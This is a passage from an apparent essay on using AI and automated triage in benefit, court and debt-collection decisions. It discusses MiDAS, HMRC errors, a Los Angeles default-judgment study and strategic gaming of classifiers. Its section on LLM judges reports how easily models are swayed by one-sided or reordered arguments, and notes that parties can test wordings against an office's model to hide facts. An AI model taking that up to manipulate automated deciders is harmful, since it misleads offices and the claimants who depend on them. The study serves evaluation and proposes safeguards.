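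Carr (2024) reported in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud and that its error rate reached 93 per cent. The agency's director switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, ruled against the four claimants who remained in the case. A state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in 2024.

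### What old files teach a predictor

An office that trains a predictor to recognise simple cases needs past files labelled as simple or not. Few offices have such labels, but most know how long each file took and may count the quick ones as simple. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for medical data, warns against similar substitutes, such as using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. That estimate is too low for a seriously ill person who can't get to a doctor, because their care costs very little. Similarly, an official can close a file quickly because it was simple, because the claimant gave up, or because nobody read it properly. A predictor trained on speed would learn to treat all three kinds as simple, and would send more cases like the neglected ones to automatic decision.

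Some exceptions are also too rare to learn from. If an exception applies to one file in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 files has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Even 10,000 files would contain only about five, and officials may have overlooked the exception in some of those. A predictor that ignored it would lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice in an overall score. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that where past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, the data may also leave out whole groups, including those whom unfair decisions would harm most.

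An exception that was rare in the training files can later become common. In its pilot, HMRC looked for absences in the previous 12 months. In the expanded scheme the match covered five years, a change HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the scheme had begun. This made it more likely that the parent's supposed absence had ended before the child was born. An official who compared the two dates would see at once that the absence was irrelevant, but a program trained on the pilot might have had very few such files to learn from.

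A predictor can be most confident about the cases it knows least about. HMRC didn't use one, but suppose it had trained a predictor on the pilot to estimate the chance that a claimant had emigrated from the apparent length of absence in weeks, w:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(w − 20))).

This gives 50 per cent at 20 weeks and 96 per cent at 52 weeks, about the longest absence in the pilot. A mother who flew out of Belfast three years ago, drove home from Dublin a week later and hasn't flown since has an apparent absence of 156 weeks. The formula gives her a probability of emigration above 99.999 per cent, the highest on the list, because her return is missing from the records. If the office automated every case above 99 per cent, it would automate hers and have officials look at the 30-week absences. It would be safer to refer to officials any case whose values lie outside the range of the training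 files, however certain the prediction.

Language models can make a similar mistake. In Demir's test with American court opinions, models often chose one of the statements offered when the correct one was not among them.

### People who don't know that their case is unusual

When a hard case is taken for a simple one, the person affected may be the only one who can correct the mistake, but they first have to know about it. Citron reported that courts had entered default judgments for child support against innocent people who never received notice that anyone had accused them of owing it. A court enters a default judgment for the party who sued when the other side doesn't respond.

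Even people who receive a notice may not learn enough from it. MiDAS's notices told claimants that they had misled the agency or concealed information from it, but didn't explain why the agency thought they had done so deliberately. Cahoo could have checked whether her employment dates were right, but she had no way of knowing that the agency had inferred her intent from her silence.

Debtors often face the same difficulty. A company that buys old debts from a bank may sue someone who has never heard of the company. The debtor may recognise the amount and assume there is no defence, without knowing that the claim is too old or that the company has to prove it owns the debt. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases.

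### Four minutes a case in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted such a judgment to a company that had bought the debt. The court's attorneys must check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. The researchers estimated from the number of requests and the available staff hours that each review took about four minutes.

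The requirements are rules by Kaplow's test, because California's legislature fixed nearly all of their content in advance. For example, the company must sue within four years of the debtor's last payment, document every sale of the debt and supply a sworn declaration. Law students trained by a lawyer checked each of the 188 files against written guidelines, taking 14 minutes on average. Three of them checked every file independently, and the majority view counted as correct.

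| What the court should have done | Share of the 188 judgments |
|---|---|
| Refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old | 4% |
| Reduced the amount | 10% |
| Required the company to amend its papers first | 32% |

One file can fail several requirements, so the three groups may overlap. If 4 per cent of 30,000 judgments a year should never have been granted, 1,200 people a year end up owing money under a judgment the company wasn't entitled to. The true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent, because the sample contained only seven or eight such cases. The researchers drew one group of 92 cases from all requests, whether granted or refused. The court had refused none of them, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

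An office that sorted its work by the type of norm, or by whether anyone objected, would have classed all these cases as simple. But a case is simple only if its facts are established, and here the company had asserted them and nobody had answered. Many of the defects took little legal judgement to find, but somebody had to notice that a date on page 40 was missing or too early, which is difficult in four minutes.

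Applying the rules also involved some hidden judgement. Before the majority vote, the students agreed in only 88 per cent of comparisons on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

### Review with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, copies out the passages that bear on the question and discards any that it can't find in the file. It then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied and gives its reasons, with links to the passages, but the reviewer makes the decision.

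In a trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave some of them the assistant. Average accuracy per requirement was about 94 per cent with the assistant and about 88 per cent without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 per cent in relative terms. Students with the assistant also took 25.9 per cent less time, about 13 seconds less per requirement.

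The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because nearly 94 per cent of the requirements in the trial were satisfied. A reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would also have scored about 94 per cent. The number of defects the students found is more informative. The table gives the counts implied by the published rates, for 204 reviews with the assistant and 204 without it.

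| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's name and address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Documents for every sale of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **89** | **67** | **75** |

The assistant therefore helped students find eight more defects, six of them by comparing two amounts. It had a larger effect on needless objections, which fell from roughly 145 to 75. It didn't help students find more defects in the sales of the debt, which take more reasoning to check, though six defects are too few to support a firm conclusion.

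Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on requirements that students without it had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. That difference was not statistically significant, so it might seem that the court could save staff time by letting the assistant decide.

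The trial doesn't justify that step. Overall accuracy can't show whether a reviewer is careful or approves everything, and a court that delegated the decision would lose the people who caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Since 94 per cent of defendants don't respond, few would be there to object.

Still, the court's existing practice would be very easy to improve on. If software alone had stopped only half of the judgments that should never have been granted, it would have spared about 600 people a year. The court could get most of that benefit without delegating any decisions if the assistant checked every file and warned staff about possible defects.

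Court staff may not use the assistant as the students did. The students were new to the work and used the assistant for one session, whereas staff who used it every day might come to trust it too much. The students also had a checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, so those working without AI rejected far more defective cases than the court had. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court.

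### Why nobody sees the missed cases

Suppose an office receives 100,000 cases, of which 10 per cent are hard. Triage sends 95 per cent of the simple cases and 8 per cent of the hard ones to an AI, which decides them automatically. Of the cases it receives, the AI gets 1 per cent of the simple ones and half of the hard ones wrong.

| | Simple | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
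| Automatic decision | 85,500 | 800 | 86,300 |
| The AI's mistakes | 855 | 400 | 1,255 |
| Officials' queue | 4,500 | 9,200 | 13,700 |

Hard cases make up only 0.9 per cent of the automatic stream but cause 32 per cent of its mistakes. The office could truthfully report that its automatic decisions are 98.5 per cent accurate, even though a claimant whose hard case was decided automatically had an even chance of a wrong decision. A manager who looked at 100 random automatic decisions would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing no hard cases.

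The office can hardly overlook the needless referrals. Officials open 4,500 files that didn't need review, about a third of their queue, and probably complain about it. If each review costs £40, the needless ones cost the office £180,000. The 800 missed hard cases create no work for anyone. If a wrong decision does £2,000 of harm, the 400 mistakes among them cost claimants £800,000, which doesn't appear in any budget.

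The office will therefore be under pressure to refer fewer cases. Suppose it loosens triage so that 98 per cent of simple cases and 20 per cent of hard ones are decided automatically by the AI. The queue shrinks from 13,700 to 9,800, and the share of it that did not need referral falls from 33 to 18 per cent. Officials and managers would see an improvement, even though the AI's mistakes would have risen from 1,255 to 1,882.

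Statisticians call the underlying problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has long had the same problem, because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect of having the disease. The patients they wrongly reassure therefore never appear in the figures as mistakes.

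Triage creates the same gap, because officials normally see only the files it refers to them. In the data-labelling experiments in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), the system likewise gets a human answer only when it asks a person to check. If an office retrains its triage on referred files alone, the training data will include the needless referrals but none of the hard cases that triage missed, so each round of training will tend to make triage refer fewer files. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty in testing a new system, since the data usually come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

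HMRC discovered its mistakes because those mistakes stopped people's payments. Calls about the scheme rose from 74 in the first week of September 2025 to 3,205 in the last week of October, and HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole hadn't risen, so monitoring that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether to have a fast track at all

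In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale objects to fast-tracking itself, especially when the state offers people something for accepting it. He imagines a contract that gives a disability claimant an extra $20 a month. In return, the state may monitor the claimant's social media, and a machine-learning program may end the benefit without appeal if it classifies the claimant as fit for work.

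Pasquale doubted that people in urgent need can weigh such an offer properly, and the way triage fails strengthens his argument. In the example with 100,000 cases, someone who accepted an automatic decision would see an average error rate of 1.5 per cent, but people whose hard cases triage had missed would face a rate of 50 per cent. Many of them would not know that their case was unusual, and neither would the office, so they could not make an informed choice about the risk.

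The offer can also harm people who turn it down. Pasquale compared this to job applicants putting their grades on their CVs. Once most applicants do so, employers assume the worst about the rest, and all but the weakest feel they have to do the same. If most claimants accepted monitoring and automatic decisions, officials might suspect the others of hiding something, and a program might even learn to treat a request for a human hearing as a sign of fraud.

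Pasquale drew his last reason from the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who argue that in a democracy anyone who judges others should be subject to judgement under the same process. Even a perfectly accurate program would fail this test, because it can't lose a benefit or go to prison.

Defenders of fast-tracking can reply that hurried people make mistakes too. Pasquale himself described *Albathani v. INS*, a 2003 case in which an American court accepted very short reviews of immigration appeals. One member of the appeal board had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, which was too little time to read the record of a hearing. An Australian judge was stricter and held that 43 minutes was not enough for a minister to consider two cases totalling more than 700 pages, a pace of just over 16 pages a minute. The pace in Los Angeles was similar, with 55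 pages in four minutes, or about 14 pages a minute.

This reply is a strong objection to the assumption that a person's signature makes a decision safe. In the Los Angeles court, people reviewed every request and refused none of the 92 in the sample. In Michigan, staff could make the fraud findings themselves, but they had to use the same decision rules as MiDAS, so a claimant who hadn't answered would have lost whether a person or the system decided. A human decision protects people with unusual cases only if the official has time to read the file and the authority to depart from the expected result.

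Pasquale didn't defend four-minute reviews either. He warned that officials who put so little thought into their decisions will find it hard to explain why software shouldn't replace them, and he wanted courts to insist on thoughtful decisions by people. The disagreement is therefore partly about money. Missed hard cases are a good reason to keep proper review in an office that can afford it, but refusing to use AI doesn't make review more careful where people already approve nearly everything.

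A fast track is easier to defend if the time it saves goes to the hard cases. Suppose the assistant saved the Los Angeles court 26 per cent of the four minutes it spends on each file, or about one minute. If the court spent all of that time on the tenth of its files with the most serious warnings, each of those would get about 13 minutes of an attorney's attention, almost as long as the researchers' students needed to find the defects.

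## Whether simple cases stay simple once parties adapt

An office usually tests triage software on past cases, whose parties didn't know what it would look for. Once people find out, some will change what they do or how they describe it. When paperwork gets cheaper, people also bring claims they wouldn't have made before, while settlements remove other disputes from the caseload. The cases the software decides in its third year may therefore differ a lot from those the office tested it on.

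### Crossing the line

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a two-move game. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, a program that accepts or rejects people according to their recorded features. Each person then changes a feature if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. In the paper's example, a school selects children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of this can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

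Suppose the school admits children who have at least 100 books, a place is worth £250 to a family and a book costs £5. Families will then buy up to 49 books, and every child with 51 or more gets in. The school can respond by raising the threshold to 149. A family with 100 books can still reach it, but a family with 99 would have to spend £250, as much as the place is worth. The school again admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their families have spent up to £245 on books just to qualify.

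Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But the correction assumes that the decision-maker knows roughly what a change costs, and that the cost is similar for everyone. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that face different costs. Suppose a poor family can afford only 20 extra books. Their child, who starts with 100, reaches 120 and the school rejects them, while a richer child who also starts with 100 gets in.

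The savings limit gives people a much stronger reason to reduce their savings than the steps below it. A claimant who would receive £600 a month before any deduction for savings gets nothing with £16,100, but after giving away £100 would get £426 a month, or £5,112 over a year. If they expected to need support for a year, they could gain by giving away anything less than £5,112 to reach the limit, so people with savings of up to about £21,100 have a reason to do this. At the bottom of the scale, someone with £6,250 who gives away £250 gains only £4.35 a month and would need almost five years to recover the money. In both cases, the incentive is stronger if the money goes to a relative who will return it later.

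Colombia's government used a score calculated from a household survey to decide who could receive social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that, at about the time local officials obtained the formula, scores suddenly began to bunch at the cut-off, creating a sharp break in the distribution exactly there. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials were changing scores to win votes. So the people who adapt to a rule may include those who enter the data, and an office that watches only its claimants would miss them.

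Canada's immigration department keeps its triage rules secret for fear of this kind of behaviour. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the results. A firm that submits many applications could find a secret cut-off between 0 and 1,000 points in about ten applications, by halving the remaining range each time. Someone who applies once can't do that, so secrecy protects the office mainly against the people least likely to game the rules. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning which documents would make their case simple.

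### Purpose tests behind numerical rules

Lawmakers often respond to gaming by adding a standard to the rule. For example, the Universal Credit Regulations have officials count money towards the savings limit if a claimant gave it away to get the benefit. The office then reduces the counted sum over time by a formula, which software can easily apply.

Before using the formula, officials must decide whether getting the benefit was a significant purpose of the gift. Suppose a woman with £19,000 gives her son £4,000 for a deposit on a flat, and claims Universal Credit six weeks later after losing her job. Her bank statement is the same whether she had promised him the money for years or had read about the limit the week before. If she didn't know about the limit, she can't have been trying to get under it. But as more people learn the rule, perhaps from an AI assistant that explains it to anyone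 who asks, fewer claimants can credibly say they didn't know it.

Besides reasonable spending, the regulations allow claimants to get within the savings limit by paying off debts. A claimant with £17,000 who owes £30,000 can pay £1,000 to a creditor and qualify. An office could let software approve that claim if the creditor confirms the payment and the debt. But an official would need to assess the claim if the payment went to an uncle who says he lent the money in cash ten years ago.

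The tax scholar David Weisbach explained in a 1999 article, "Formalism in the Tax Law", why rules so often need this kind of support. Drafters concentrate on common transactions because working out the right treatment of rare ones takes more effort than it seems worth. Taxpayers then look for rare transactions that the rules treat too generously, and use them until they become common. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, is a response to this. It lets the tax authority cancel the advantage of a scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, even if the scheme complies with every detailed rule.

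Weisbach's point applies to the software as well as the law. Once advisers discover that a predictor ignores a rare exception, they have a reason to produce files that fit the exception, so its past frequency is no longer a guide to how much harm the omission can do.

An anti-avoidance standard makes the law fairer but harder to automate fully. Before the standard, an office needed only a claimant's savings balance and a date. With it, the office may have to ask why a claimant made any large withdrawal in the months before the claim, even if the claimant never thought about benefits when spending the money. The office can still automate claims in which savings have been low and steady for a year, because there are no large withdrawals to explain.

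### Persuading the model

Parties can also improve their arguments without changing the facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps when a model decides the case. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then acted as judges, and each read the facts with one argument from each side.

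Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win half its cases if the judge looks only at the merits. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to 90 per cent of the time. They also swapped the order of the two arguments and counted how often the result changed. In a third test, the judge first decided without any arguments and then saw only an argument for the opposite result.

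| Judge | Largest win rate of one advocate over another | Result changes when the order is swapped | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last two columns.

GPT-5-nano looks the most independent of the five judges in the first column, but it probably can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Swapping the order changed its decision more than half the time, and it was usually persuaded when it heard only one side. An office that chose a judge only by how often the better advocate won would pick GPT-5-nano, even though it is the worst judge in the table.

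The last column is the most relevant to a benefit office, where nobody argues against the claimant. The differences in that column are very large. Every open-weight model changed its answer in at least 72 per cent of cases, and one version of Qwen did so in 93 per cent. Suttle and Lillis noted that organisations deploying legal tools may prefer open-weight models for security, because these can run on their own computers. An office that chose one to protect claimants' files could end up with a model that agrees with nearly every well-written letter.

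A model that changes its answer after reading a good new point is behaving as a good judge would, and experienced judges had split on all of these questions. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without it in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, which is some evidence that the models responded to legal content. But two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the model judges consistently did. The models were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't value.

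The experiment didn't include human judges, so it can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. It also didn't include simple cases, so it didn't test Suttle and Lillis's plausible expectation that competent deciders would get those right whatever the parties argued. The models date from 2025, and the larger commercial ones were swayed much less than the small ones, so current models may well do better.

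In cases with two parties, an inexpensive safeguard is for the office to run each case twice, with the arguments in both orders, and send it to a person if the answers differ. With Gemini, about one in nine of these very hard cases would have gone to a person. For a claim with only one party, the office could ask a second model to write the best argument against the claimant before the first model decides. That would be closer to the two-sided test, in which DeepSeek-chat's answers, for example, depended less on a single argument. But the office would also be paying for arguments against claimants who may have no lawyer.

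### More claims when claiming is cheap

AI also changes who starts a case. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers about 4.6 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of cases for two decades, but 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports 41,490 cases from people without lawyers that year, nearly twice the average before AI.

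The increase was concentrated in cases that mostly require a well-organised account of the facts, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the period.

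These cases also take up more of the courts' time. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in their first 180 days than before AI, and they weren't ending any sooner. A court that planned its staffing by the number of cases would have underestimated the work.

In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critic objected that the figures can't prove that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy agree that their study is descriptive, since everyone got access to the same models at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The timing does point to AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points per year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 3 points per year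 afterwards. That gradual acceleration is more consistent with people slowly learning to use a technology than with a single change in the law.

Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may not be why these complaints did worse, because more of the people who filed them seem to have been suing for the first time. Either way, citations are a worse guide to a complaint's quality than they were when people without lawyers found them hard to produce. A triage system trained on complaints from 2020 could mistake a fluent, well-referenced but hopeless claim for one that a lawyer had checked.

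Debt claims are increasing too, though there is less evidence that AI is the reason. According to California Courts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), filings in 2025 reached 198 per cent of their 2019 level in St. Louis County, Missouri, and 168 per cent in Suffolk County, Massachusetts. The Journalist's Resource reports that LVNV Funding, one of the busiest debt buyers, has increased its filings by 350 per cent since 2019. Worledge and colleagues, citing Shah and Levy, warned that debt buyers may use AI to file more claims. But Shah and Levy studied people who sue without a lawyer, which companies generally can't do in federal court.

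Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) describes a report in which the National Center for State Courts suggested AI as a partial cause of a rise in contract cases, which include debt claims. These cases rose by 21 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, while other civil cases didn't rise in the same way. Most of the 2022 increase came before the public had ChatGPT, so any AI that contributed to it must have been of another kind, such as software that sorts accounts and fills in forms.

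The economics are clearer than the cause. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, says in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that the marginal cost of a claim has fallen and that debt buyers can now profit from smaller balances. Suppose a company recovers, on average, 40 per cent of what it sues for. If the cost of each case falls from $300 to $100, the smallest debt worth suing over falls from $750 to $250. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $400 debt, so many of the additional cases will probably go unanswered. Like the default judgments in Los Angeles, they will look simple because nobody has tested the company's facts.

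Some legislatures have responded by adding rules. Pew Charitable Trusts reported in July 2026 that Virginia and Washington had passed laws requiring companies to file documents such as the original contract and a record of each sale of the debt. Such laws raise the cost of a claim and give software definite items to check. They achieve little if nobody checks the documents, and research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar requirements, suggests that courts may not be checking thoroughly.

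### Which disputes are left

Most disputes never reach a decision, and those that do are not a random sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984). Two parties who agree about the likely result can save the cost of a trial by settling. They go to court when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant, which happens if

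P − D > C / J,

where P is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, D is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the extra cost to both of a trial over a settlement, and J is the sum in dispute.

If J is £20,000 and C is £6,000, the two estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points for the case to go to trial. Such a gap is unlikely when the law and facts plainly favour one side. It is much more likely in a close case, where a small difference in how the parties see the evidence changes the predicted winner. Priest and Klein concluded that most cases left for trial are close, and that plaintiffs will win about half of them whether the law is strict or lenient.

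Automation can affect both sides of the inequality. If an AI arbitrator reduces C from £6,000 to £1,000, the parties' estimates need to differ by only just over 5 points for them to go ahead, so they will bring disputes that they would once have settled, many of them fairly simple. But if both can ask the same model for a forecast, their estimates may come within 3 points of each other, and they will settle after all. An arbitrator that is both cheap and predictable could therefore receive few cases but an unusually difficult mix, even though the underlying disputes hadn't changed.

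The theory assumes two parties who can both assess the case and bargain over it. It works less well when the decision matters more to one side, such as a company that wants a precedent for thousands of similar claims. It doesn't work at all when the defendant never replies, because nobody has settled the easy cases or contested the hard ones. It partly applies to appeals from a benefit office. The office rarely bargains, but claimants who think they will lose tend not to appeal, so doubtful decisions make up a larger share of appeals than of the office's work as a whole. Appeals still exclude hard cases where the claimant didn't realise that the decision was open to doubt.

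### Retraining on people who have adapted

An office whose predictor has become less accurate will usually retrain it on recent cases. But those cases reflect people's reactions to the old version, and people will react to the new one too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when repeated retraining stops changing the predictor. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

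Let θₜ stand for the settings of the current model, and D(θₜ) for the cases that arise while it is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that would have made the smallest average error on those cases:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ),

where ℓ measures the error on one case. Strategic classification is a special case of this, in which D changes because people alter their features to get a better result. The general version needs no theory of what people want. It needs only a number ε that limits how far the cases can shift when the settings change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here γ is the least amount by which the error function curves, and β is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. In plainer terms, people's reactions must be mild compared with how firmly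 the data determine the best model.

Suppose a council predicts the average cost of an emergency boiler repair and pays bills close to the prediction without question. Bills would average £300 if nobody knew the prediction, but every pound in the prediction adds 25 pence to the average bill. The council starts by predicting £300, and bills rise to £375. It retrains, predicts £375, and bills rise to about £394. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at £400. With squared error, the limit γ/β is 1, and the reaction here is 0.25. If each pound in the prediction added a full pound to the average bill, bills would rise to £600, £900, £1,200 and so on, and each prediction would be £300 too low.

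Once the parties have settled, the council is paying a third too much, but its accuracy figures would show no problem because its prediction is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a stable model is close to the best one under certain conditions, including that people react only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that stable and best models can still be far apart, and gave an example in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error.

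Sharp thresholds are especially likely to break the condition, because a tiny change in the model can make many people change their behaviour at once. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, each round of retraining reverses the previous one indefinitely. Something similar could happen to an office that sends every claim with a joint account to an official. Claimants close their joint accounts, the next model classes the few that remain as harmless, and the office stops checking them. Claimants then open joint accounts again, which gives the office a reason to resume checking.

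### What adaptation does to the error rate

In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the AI got 1 per cent of simple cases and half of hard ones wrong. Suppose the AI stays the same, but adaptation raises the share of cases that are hard from 10 to 20 per cent, and the share of hard cases that pass as simple from 8 to 25 per cent. Triage still sends 95 per cent of simple cases to the AI.

| | Automatic decisions | Mistakes | Error rate | Officials' queue |
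|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 86,300 | 1,255 | 1.5% | 13,700 |
| Hard cases rise to 20% | 77,600 | 1,560 | 2.0% | 22,400 |
| A quarter of hard cases pass as simple | 88,000 | 2,105 | 2.4% | 12,000 |
| Both | 81,000 | 3,260 | 4.0% | 19,000 |
| Hard cases fall to 5% | 90,650 | 1,103 | 1.2% | 9,350 |

Either change alone adds at most about one percentage point, but together they add two and a half, because the higher miss rate applies to twice as many hard cases. Of the 3,260 mistakes, 2,500 are in hard cases, up from 400. At £2,000 a mistake, total harm rises from £2.5 million to £6.5 million a year.

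When parties disguise hard cases without bringing more of them, the queue gets shorter and mistakes increase, as also happens when an office loosens triage. Here, the disguised cases increase mistakes by two-thirds. If hard cases become more common and triage stays the same, the change is at least easy to notice, because the queue grows by more than 60 per cent.

The last row shows adaptation in the other direction, with hard cases becoming rarer. The error rate hardly falls, because most of the remaining mistakes are in simple cases. But the queue shrinks by almost a third, which gives officials more time for each file.

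### When clear rules make cases simpler

Cases can become simpler because people who know a rule can follow it. Kaplow argued that because rules are easier to learn than standards, they lead more people to find out what the law requires before they act. A driver who knows the limit is 70 and drives at 68 has complied, so there is no case to decide. If the Canadian immigration department publishes a list of required documents, applicants can send complete files, which are easier to decide. Few people would call this gaming, but in Hardt and colleagues' model it is the same behaviour as buying books, because in both cases a person changes a feature when doing so leaves them better off.

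The two differ in whether changing the feature serves the rule's purpose. Driving more slowly makes the road safer, but unread books don't make a child a better student. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring is of the second kind. Applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines, but by assumption this had no effect on whether they would repay. Most real features are a mix of the two. A claimant who pays off £1,000 of debt to get under the savings limit also ends up with less debt.

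Parties can also act strategically when the norm is vague. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital but doesn't know what this would cost them. Under a standard, the regulator watches what banks do before deciding how much capital is enough, and can learn about their costs from their behaviour. A large bank knows this and can take advantage of it.

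Suppose extra capital at a country's only large bank would benefit the public by £10 million. It would cost the bank £6 million now, or £12 million if it had to reorganise later. Under a rule announced in advance, the bank spends the £6 million. Under a standard, the bank holds little capital and waits. By the time the regulator decides, requiring more would cost £12 million for a benefit of £10 million, so a regulator who weighs costs and benefits won't require it. With hundreds of small banks, none can influence the outcome alone, and the regulator can often learn enough for a standard to work better than a rule. Kotowski and his co-authors assumed that everyone obeys rules perfectly, so their model leaves out the avoidance Weisbach had written about earlier and makes rules look somewhat better than they are.

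In official decisions, a debt buyer with 10,000 claims is in the same position as the large bank. Unlike a debtor with one case, it can vary its paperwork, see which versions a court's model accepts, and use the best one in every later case. Standards used to offer some protection against this, because a party couldn't try out 200 versions of a letter on the official who would decide. If the party can run the same language model as the office, it can do so in an afternoon. Louise could use that access to check whether she would lose her benefit by moving in with Andy, but someone else could use it to find the wording that hides a relationship.

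| | Cases tend to get simpler | Cases tend to get harder |
|---|---|---|
| What the feature shows | The conduct that the law wants, such as a lower speed | A sign of something else, such as books at home |
| What a small change gains | A little, as with £4.35 steps | A lot, as at the £16,000 limit |
| Who supplies the evidence | A bank, an employer or another third party | The person who benefits from the decision |
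| Who the parties are | Many people with one case each | A few organisations with thousands |
| How people learn the rule | A published text that is the same for everyone | Repeated trials that only some can afford |

The savings limit appears on both sides of this table. Banks can confirm balances and most claimants have only one claim, but the limit is a cliff and a low balance is only a rough sign of need. The government could remove the cliff by letting the deduction continue at £4.35 for each further £250. Giving away £250 would then raise an award by at most £4.35 a month, so officials would have far fewer suspicious gifts to investigate and software could safely decide more claims. But a claimant whose award was £600 before the deduction would still get something with savings of £40,250. Parliament would have to decide whether simpler cases justify paying benefits to people with that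 much in the bank.

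## Checking delegated decisions and taking them back

A class of cases that is safe to delegate at first can become unsafe when the parties, the law or the model changes. Appeals won't reliably show this, because they reveal only the mistakes that someone notices and can afford to contest. The office therefore needs to pick automatic decisions at random and have officials decide the same cases again.

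### Random audits

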